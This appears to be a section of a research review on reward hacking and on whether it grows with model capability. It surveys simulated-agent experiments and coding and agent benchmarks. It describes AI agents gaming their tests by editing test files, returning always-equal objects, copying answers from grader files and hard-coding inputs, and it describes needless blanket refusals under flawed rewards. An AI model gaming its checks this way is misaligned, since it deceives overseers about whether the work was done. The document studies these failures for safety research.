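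None of these results predicts when simple objectives will become inadequate. They represent an optimiser's strength by how long it runs, which policies it can choose or the parameter $\lambda$, and none converts these measures into model size or the length of task that a model can complete. In the four-goods example, the objective becomes inadequate when the last of the 60 spare units is gone. With 6 spare units this would happen almost at once, and with 600 much later. The theorems don't give the equivalent number for a real objective. Finding it requires training systems of different strengths on the same objective and measuring both their scores and how well they achieve what people actually wanted.

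## Experiments that raise capability while the objective stays fixed

A newly released model may game its tests more often than its predecessor did, but greater capability is only one possible reason, because the developer has usually changed the training data, the rewards and the safety training as well. To isolate the effect of capability in a controlled experiment, researchers train systems of different capability on the same stated objective and score each one on a second measure that training never used. If the second score falls as capability rises, the claim that simple objectives become less adequate holds for that objective.

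This design works only when researchers can compute the second score, which represents what people want. Developers often settle for simple objectives because they can't compute such a score. The experiments therefore use simulated problems in which somebody has written down the "true" reward, or they use a large model as the judge. They also test systems far weaker than today's best.

### Nine faulty rewards in simulated worlds

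Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) raised this question early, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated environments. In one, the agent set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitate human drivers. In the others, it tightened or loosened social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment, they wrote a true reward and at least one faulty version, and trained the agents only on the faulty ones.

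| Environment | Fault in the stated reward | True reward falls in larger agents? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
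| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the agent's neural network. They varied this number by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. The true reward fell as the network grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a particular size, and the agent's behaviour changed in kind. Later authors cite these sharp changes as phase transitions.

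The type of fault seems to matter. Four of the rewards covered the right things but underweighted one of them, and the true reward fell in only one of those cases. The other five left something out, substituted a different quantity or measured too small an area, and the true reward fell in four of them. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect from the theorems about incomplete objectives.

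The best-known case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the true reward was for short average commutes and the stated reward was for high average speed. Small agents learned to merge the self-driving car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents kept it stopped on the ramp. This let highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

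Average speed can rise even as the average journey gets longer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, the ten travel at 20 metres per second and the eleventh at 15, for an average speed of 19.5 and an average journey of 52 seconds. If it stops, the ten travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 22.7 even with the stationary car counted as zero. But if the wait stretches that car's journey to ten minutes, the average journey is 91 seconds. A car's speed can't fall below zero, so one stranded car can lower the stated reward only slightly, but it can lengthen the average journey without limit.

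Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, both very early in training and at its end. In most cases it was clearly positive and the agents still hacked the proxy, so such failures do not require an absurdly bad proxy. The exception was the highway merge, where the correlation was negative. The most famous example therefore also had the worst proxy, and a designer might have caught the problem by comparing the two rewards on a sample of journeys.

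Two of the other cases are debatable as failures. In the epidemic, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward only because that reward also penalizes the political damage from imposing rules before the public sees much illness. The larger glucose agent gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk further. It failed because the true reward was based on the expected bill, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. A poor patient might well prefer the cheaper treatment, but many others would choose the safer one.

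In one Riverraid experiment, greater capability raised both the stated reward and the true reward. The stated reward was for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which players normally build up by destroying enemies. Larger agents steered better, shot less and survived much longer, and they collected points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game runs on, but this didn't reverse the overall trend.

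The other three measures of capability had one test each. In Riverraid, where the stated reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The same stated reward had looked harmless when only the agent's size varied, so a reward can look harmless as one kind of capability grows but cause problems as another does. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration barely changed the stated reward but lowered the true one. In the epidemic task, more testing for infection gave the agent better information, but the stated reward did not clearly rise and the true reward fell slightly.

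Monitoring a system by extrapolating from smaller versions can miss sudden drops, because the smaller versions give little warning of them. Pan and colleagues tried to detect faulty agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted small agent. A useful detector should nearly always rate a faulty agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, and guessing would do so half the time. Each of their three detectors did so less than 60% of the time on at least one of five tasks.

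### How far a learned reward can be pushed

The nine faulty rewards were formulas that somebody wrote, but language models often train on a learned reward model, whose faults nobody chose. To measure these faults, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

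They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's by $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence that appears in the usual training penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed these curves:

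$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of optimising and $\beta$ is the rate at which the benefit wears off, and each method has its own values. If best-of-n had $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score would peak at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the score would be back to zero, so choosing the best of about 24 million answers would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and found that it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

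Larger proxy reward models did better, and their $\beta$ shrank smoothly as they grew. The proxy is the stated objective in this experiment, so enlarging it improves the objective without changing the capability of the system being trained. The result is therefore not evidence that capability helps.

Testing whether a fixed objective becomes less adequate as capability grows requires keeping the reward model fixed while using a larger language model. Gao and colleagues did this with language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. To the researchers' surprise, its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the fivefold increase in size did not make the reward model easier to exploit.

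That result is the clearest evidence against a simple version of the decay claim, but it comes from only two policy model sizes. Gao and colleagues say that testing more sizes might reveal trends. They also note that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their laws may break down for models that can. The gold model is itself a reward model of the same design as the proxies, so the experiment cannot detect errors they share relative to human judgment.

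More optimisation eventually hurt in every setting, which matches the decay claim if "capability" means thoroughness of search. The divergence penalty that developers use to restrain optimisation didn't improve the trade-off. The gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping early, although this result may depend on training settings. Collecting fresh judgements looks more promising. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times during optimisation, the fitted curve implies an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$. This gain was calculated under simplifying assumptions, not measured, but it agrees with the theoretical case for revising an objective before it fails.

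The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Smaller models in these experiments relied more on simple features such as an answer's length, so greater capability can reduce this kind of exploitation.

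How much optimisation can a learned reward withstand? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the limit to the number of comparisons, $M$, behind the reward model. In their theory, each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to any one request. With a divergence budget of $K$, no method can improve on the starting model by more than

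$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part limits how far the model may move. The other part reflects the fact that comparisons give information only about the answers in them, so the most anyone can do is choose the best of those answers. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. If $p = 1$, the gain is capped at $3.9\sigma$ with a thousand comparisons and $5.4\sigma$ with a million, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the cap by 38%.

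To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Marklund and colleagues, they assume that the values of different outputs are independent, but the close fit suggests that this assumption does little harm here. In practice, this implies that a stronger optimiser quickly reaches the limit of what a fixed set of judgements can support, and that collecting more judgements brings diminishing returns.

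### Language models of different sizes under one reward

Two experiments from 2026 train language models of several sizes on the same reward, and their results go in opposite directions.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that take both images and text. The model was given questions paired with images and had to answer the harmless ones and refuse the risky ones. The "outcome-only" reward depends only on the question's risk label and whether the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. The "answer-aware" reward adds credit for using words from a reference answer. A third reward gives further credit for naming things visible in the image. A much larger model judged which replies were hacks, such as needless refusals or generic text. The table gives the percentage of replies judged to be hacks on questions with clear risk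 labels.

| Parameters | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Hacking falls with size under all three rewards, and the published reward formula may explain why. Under the outcome-only reward, a model gains 3 points for refusing a risky question and loses 3 for answering it. It gains 1.5 points for answering a harmless question and loses 1.5 for refusing it. About 36% of the training questions were risky. Before any adjustment for length, a model that can't tell the two types apart averages 0.12 points by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything, while a model that always decides correctly averages 2.04. Refusing everything is therefore the best strategy for a model that can't do the task, but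 a more capable model can score much higher by judging each question.

The outcome-only reward remained inadequate for larger models, however. The judge also compared each model's replies before and after reinforcement learning, and rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's replies as worse after training. The reward formula is again a likely cause, because it deducts 0.01 points per word. That deduction cancels the whole reward for a 150-word answer to a harmless question but barely reduces the reward for a curt, useless one, so even a model with better judgement about risk has an incentive to give curt replies.

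The answer-aware reward improved replies on average at every model size, but 11.9% of the largest model's replies were still hacks and 26.4% were worse than before. Including questions of uncertain risk raised the hacking rate to 15.8%. Adding credit for image keywords made the objective easier to exploit and the results worse at every size, apparently because a model can mention objects without using them.

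These percentages come from 320 test questions, so the drop between 8 and 32 billion parameters under the outcome-only reward amounts to two or three replies. Yao and colleagues tested only one family of models, and the judge belongs to the same family. They also found that the benefit of size depends on the training algorithm. In a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, increasing model size from 2 to 8 billion parameters cut hacking from 67.2% to 45.5% under one algorithm. Under another, hacking stayed near 67%, and the share of harmless questions with worse replies rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

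Larger models exploited flawed tests more in a coding experiment. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems with an incomplete test suite that had three deliberate weaknesses. One let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. A complete test suite, which was not used in the reward, provided the true score. They counted a submission as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the faulty tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

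By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of submissions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from one with 7 billion and 65% from one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern. It is hard to locate a threshold from only three sizes, and the smallest model's low rate of hacking doesn't mean it solved the problems legitimately.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the two scores diverged during training, much as the gold and proxy scores did for Gao and colleagues. The pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% about 100 steps into training and then fell to 12%.

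The model could describe the hacking before it hacked frequently. At intervals during training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it might pass without being right. They measured how often the model answered all three questions well when the solution was a hack. This rate rose about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. It was also higher in larger models, ending at 0.10 in the smallest, 0.62 in the middle one and 0.78 in the largest. Suppressing the corresponding patterns of internal activity reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, which suggests that these patterns contribute to hacking, but it also increased ordinary failures.

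The model also described its hacks more accurately as training went on. At step 40, its reasoning treated them as correct solutions 82% of the time. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the program didn't do the task. Training on a faulty pass rate made the model better at distinguishing passing from doing the task, and it used that ability to pass. This is direct evidence that the decay and comprehension claims can both be true.

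When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses in the tests partway through training, the model switched to exploiting the third. Rewarding it on the complete tests instead cut hacking from 40% to 3% but barely changed its ability to identify hacks. When the faulty tests returned, frequent hacking resumed after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers who plan to revise objectives as they fail therefore face a lasting risk from a model's earlier training on a bad one.

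### Errors that come from the model and errors that come from the objective

A capable system can also fail without exploiting anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model's errors are consistent, as they would be if it pursued the wrong goal, or scattered. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 100 times and is wrong 40 times. If all 40 wrong answers are C, it has a systematic leaning. If they are spread over B, C and D, the failures look more like accidents. The standard decomposition is

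$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total.

One study tested language models from a single family, with up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend is noisy. The study also trained small models of increasing size to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner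 than they learned to reach it reliably. Across question-answering, coding and safety tasks, errors also became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or acted.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. They believe the objectives in their tasks, which were to give the correct answer or write code that passes every test, had no meaningful fault. They divide bias into two components, the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability reduces variance and the first component but can't reduce the second, which they worry would come to dominate. The decay claim is about the second component, so their results, which are about the errors that capability removes, don't count against it.

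### When growth closes a loophole and when it opens one

The two components of bias can also cancel. Suppose a faulty objective would put a perfect optimiser 0.4 away from what people wanted, but a weak system misses that optimum by 0.3 in the opposite direction, leaving it only 0.1 away. As the system improves and its shortfall disappears, its total bias grows to 0.4. If both components had pointed the same way, the same improvement would have reduced the bias from 0.7 to 0.4. The small highway agents had opposing errors like these. They weren't good enough at maximising average speed to discover that keeping the ramp shut would increase it, so traffic kept moving.

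A more capable system is better both at doing the task and at finding loopholes, so the outcome depends partly on whether a loophole earns more reward than doing the task as intended. Stopping the car on the ramp earned more than any merge could, so an agent that optimised well enough was bound to stop there. Blanket refusal earned less than answering sensibly, so the image models moved away from it as they became more capable. Under the outcome-only reward, a curt reply to a harmless question earned more than a full answer, and even the largest model got worse.

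The coding case lies in between, because an honest solution and a hack could both earn full marks. How much a hack raised the score depended on the problem's difficulty. The 14-billion-parameter model never passed more than 49% of the complete tests, so cheating raised its score on everything it couldn't solve, but would have gained it little on problems it could reliably solve. If this is right, a pass rate should become safer for any fixed set of problems as models become able to solve them, but stay dangerous for problems at the edge of their ability, where developers have most reason to train. This is an inference from the pattern of results, because Hägele and colleagues varied difficulty but had no faulty reward, and the studies with faulty rewards didn't vary difficulty systematically.

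The experiments also don't point to a common level of capability at which simple objectives fail. Pan and colleagues found phase transitions in small control networks, while the coding models began to hack heavily between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Under rewards with obvious faults, the image models hacked less as they grew, up to 32 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but exploited the reward model about as much. The threshold seems to depend on the reward and the task, so one found in a traffic simulator can't be used to predict when a coding agent's tests will become inadequate.

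## Comparisons of frontier models by how often they game their tasks

The controlled experiments used systems far weaker than today's best. Outside researchers mostly have to study the strongest models as developers release them, by giving them tasks that contain a loophole and counting how often the models exploit it. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, with conflicting results on whether more capable models game their tasks more often. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the evidence on frequency mixed but finds that the hacks grow more sophisticated with capability.

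### Tests that no honest program can pass

Ordinary coding tests can't distinguish a real solution from a trick that passes them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addresses this by using a language model to alter tests so that they contradict the written task. Its tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for bug fixes in real software with many files. In the "one-off" version, the model changes one expected answer, for example from 4 to 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The prompt tells the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is flawed, so an agent that passes the altered tests has cheated.

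Zhong and colleagues tested eight models and measured each model's capability by its score on the unaltered benchmark. On the SWE-bench tasks, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the highest scorer, cheated on 54.0% of the conflicting tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks. Among Anthropic's models, however, the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7.

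Cheating rates depended at least as much on the test conditions as on the model. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under two loosely worded prompts, but under the strictest prompt GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's only to 33%. The gap between these two models therefore depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop also reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

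Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the test file, which was how Claude models usually cheated. Read-only tests didn't stop subtler tricks, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any answer.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the link between cheating and capability. A model that tries to cheat and fails does not pass, so it looks honest. The agents could also read and edit the tests on the unaltered tasks, so a model willing to cheat may have raised its capability score by cheating on those tasks too.

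In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor looked for a different kind of shortcut. Rogero reports that Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one. Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, whereas in ImpossibleBench the exception was Claude. A retrieved fix still works, so a company that wants its bug fixed may be content with it, but it makes the benchmark less useful as a measure of ability.

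### When incompetence looks like gaming

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They gave agents 30 large programming jobs, from a JSON parser that takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution to an operating-system kernel that takes about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that checks each feature separately. A hidden suite checks the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test runs a query that does all three. The specification demands these combinations, so a correct program passes both suites. The measure is

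$$\Delta = s_{\mathrm{val}} - s_{\mathrm{test}},$$

the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

Every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The average gap between the two was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had a gap. The gap also grew with the size of the job. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points between the smallest job and the largest. The relationship is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

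Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap, and some of it clearly does come from reward hacking. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table. But an honest beginner also produces a gap if they get joining and grouping to work separately but not together. Suppose a weak agent that never cheats passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones, while a strong agent memorises a few of the visible tests and passes 98% and 85%. The gaps are 43 and 13 points, so the weak agent appears to cheat about three times as much as the strong one, even though it never cheats.

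The near-perfect visible scores make this worse. If $s_{\mathrm{val}}$ is about 1 for every model, $\Delta$ is about $1 - s_{\mathrm{test}}$, so ranking models by their gap is the same as ranking them by how many hidden tests they fail. The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps then shows little more than that stronger models write better software.

Other work suggests that inspecting the code is a better way to identify gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests, then checked several detection methods against human review. A judge model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. Shetty and Jain (2025) ran an automated hack detector on GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make programs faster. On average, it classed 30%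 of a model's solutions as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests, so only about two-fifths of the hacks failed the tests. Using a gap between test scores to measure gaming can count honest mistakes as gaming and miss tricks that also pass the hidden tests.

SpecBench is more convincing as a measure of the specification gap, because a database that fails on real queries is the same problem for a customer whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. Models whose software differed greatly in quality had nearly the same pass rate on the visible tests, so that rate no longer indicated quality. Letting agents keep revising their code against the visible tests did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. On a job of fixed size, though, greater capability made the pass rate more trustworthy, which is evidence against the simplest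 form of the decay claim.

### Shortcuts that an agent can decline

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents cheat on tasks they could complete honestly, unlike impossible tests, where an agent has to cheat or fail. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. One task is to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 listed the task's folder, found a file meant for the grader that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps.

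Fixed rules flag such behaviour from the record of the agent's commands, whether or not its answer is right. Each task also has a hard version, which takes more work to solve honestly but has the same shortcuts available. The table gives percentages for all 13 models.

| Developer | Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
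| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | 82.6 | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 84.8 | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 86.7 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
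| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between capability, measured by task success, and the standard exploit rate is only about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a group. Among OpenAI's five models, the correlation is about 0.88. Among Anthropic's models, the exploit rate rises with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then falls to zero in the two most capable. Whether gaming appears to increase or decrease with capability therefore depends on which models a researcher tests.

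A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning makes models exploit loopholes more often. V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning without that step. R1-Zero's success rate is only 3.4 points higher than V3's, but it exploits loopholes more than twenty times as often, and the difference in exploitation appears in all four types of task. Thaman also finds that, at each of the four developers, models that rely most heavily on reinforcement learning exploit loopholes more than models that combine it with other training.

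Thaman closed loopholes by moving the grader's files out of reach, checking intermediate steps and tightening the rules for submissions. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed. Developers can therefore keep using a simple objective for longer if they protect the measurement. However, Thaman expects these measures to become less effective as more capable models find subtler exploits.

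Access controls can't remove a shortcut in data the agent needs. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) asked seven agents to build prediction models and raise their score on a public test set. In one task, each source, such as a user or device, has many records, and the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test set. An agent can look up a source's earlier results instead of learning a general pattern. This raises the public score, but the method fails on a hidden set of new sources.

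Judge models classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 76.1% and Kimi K2.5 lowest at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low largely because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. In the runs where it engaged with the task, its rate was 46.8%. Model size within a family made no consistent difference. Opus 4.6 hacked somewhat more often than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 (69.4%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash (62.2% against 65.3%), but the margins of error overlapped in both comparisons.

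Some of this may not be gaming. Averaging a customer's past records is ordinary practice if the finished program will serve the same customers, and the prompt in half of the runs asked only for a better score. The prompt in the other half warned against these shortcuts. I give more weight to those runs, where the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, placed text games inside a simulated file system and planted detectable cheats in it, such as a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's code or, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Software, rather than a judge model, records whether the agent uses a cheat. They measure capability as the share of games a model wins when it doesn't hack.

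Across 12 models, average hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between a model's hack rate and its hack-free win rate is about 0.33, but falls to 0.08 when the weakest player, Gemma 4, is excluded. A model's rate on one kind of cheat is a poor predictor of its rate on another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of its series of games but read the hidden solution in only 10%, while o3 never read its opponent's instructions but read the solution in 29%.

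### The newest models

The security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026, with reward hacking among its 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 followed at 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Fakti.bg gives the same figures. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

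Some of the strongest models available gamed these tasks least, so gaming doesn't inevitably become more frequent as capability grows. But gaming rates vary so widely between developers that the differences probably reflect how each company trains its models more than how capable the models are. The twenty-five scenarios also cover only a small part of what an agent might exploit.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as Gray Swan clients and reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The clients include the developers at both the top and the bottom of the ranking, so Gray Swan has no obvious commercial reason to favour either. The board seat is a more specific conflict, since an OpenAI model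 came first. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

GPT-5's 54.0% in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in 2026 come from different tasks, one of which could not be completed honestly, so they should not be read as a trend. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, likewise avoided comparing numbers across papers whose protocols differed enough to change what the numbers mean.

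### Why the trends conflict

The four benchmarks with data on how gaming changes with capability differ in the tasks they give agents and in how they treat an agent that simply fails.

| Study | Can honest work earn full marks? | Measure of capability | Gaming in more capable models | How plain failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Score on the unaltered tasks | Generally more | As honesty |
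| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | MMLU score | Less | As gaming |
| Thaman | Yes | Task success | No clear trend | As honesty, if the agent used no shortcut |
| Roth and colleagues | Yes | Games won without hacking | No clear trend | As honesty, if the agent used no shortcut |

ImpossibleBench and SpecBench could show opposite trends simply because they treat failure differently. Among models equally willing to cheat, the least skilled would get a low cheating rate in ImpossibleBench because its tricks don't work, but a large gap in SpecBench because its programs fail the hidden tests. Measured gaming would therefore rise with skill in ImpossibleBench and fall with skill in SpecBench. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since even weak models can edit a test file, but it means the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

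The effect of greater ability also depends on whether the task has an honest solution. No agent can honestly satisfy contradictory tests, so greater ability can only improve its cheating. When honest work can succeed, ability makes that work easier too, and a stronger model has less to gain from a shortcut. The results for the image models and the highway agents in the controlled experiments differed for a similar reason.

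The measures of capability aren't interchangeable either. MMLU tests knowledge, and a model can score well on it without being good at finding a grader's files. Thaman's success rate counts answers that the agent copied, so exploiting a task can make a model look more capable. If a model hacks mostly in the games that are hardest for it, the remaining games are easier, and its hack-free win rate overstates its skill.

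Each developer's training can also reverse the trend within a single benchmark, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in Thaman's results. The average across models depends on which ones the researchers included.

### Gaming rises with difficulty

Results are much more consistent across benchmarks on the effect of task difficulty. All 13 models Thaman tested used shortcuts more often on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 steps on the hard tasks and 12 on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never used a shortcut on the standard tasks but did in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the hard ones. An increase that small in a single model could be chance, but increases in all 13 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

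Roth and colleagues got the same result with games. They made the word-guessing game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and two puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffles. Most models hacked more with each increase in difficulty. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, more data made the honest pattern easier to learn, and the overall hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, although it didn't fall in the task where agents could look up earlier results. SpecBench's growing gap on larger jobs is also consistent with more hacking on harder tasks, though it's unclear how much of the gap is gaming.

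This supports an explanation that the controlled experiments could only suggest, which is that a pass rate is safest on problems a model can reliably solve and most dangerous on problems at the edge of its ability. It also shows how a fixed benchmark can mislead. The benchmark's tasks get easier for models as they improve, so gaming may fall on the benchmark without falling as much in actual use, where people give better models harder work.

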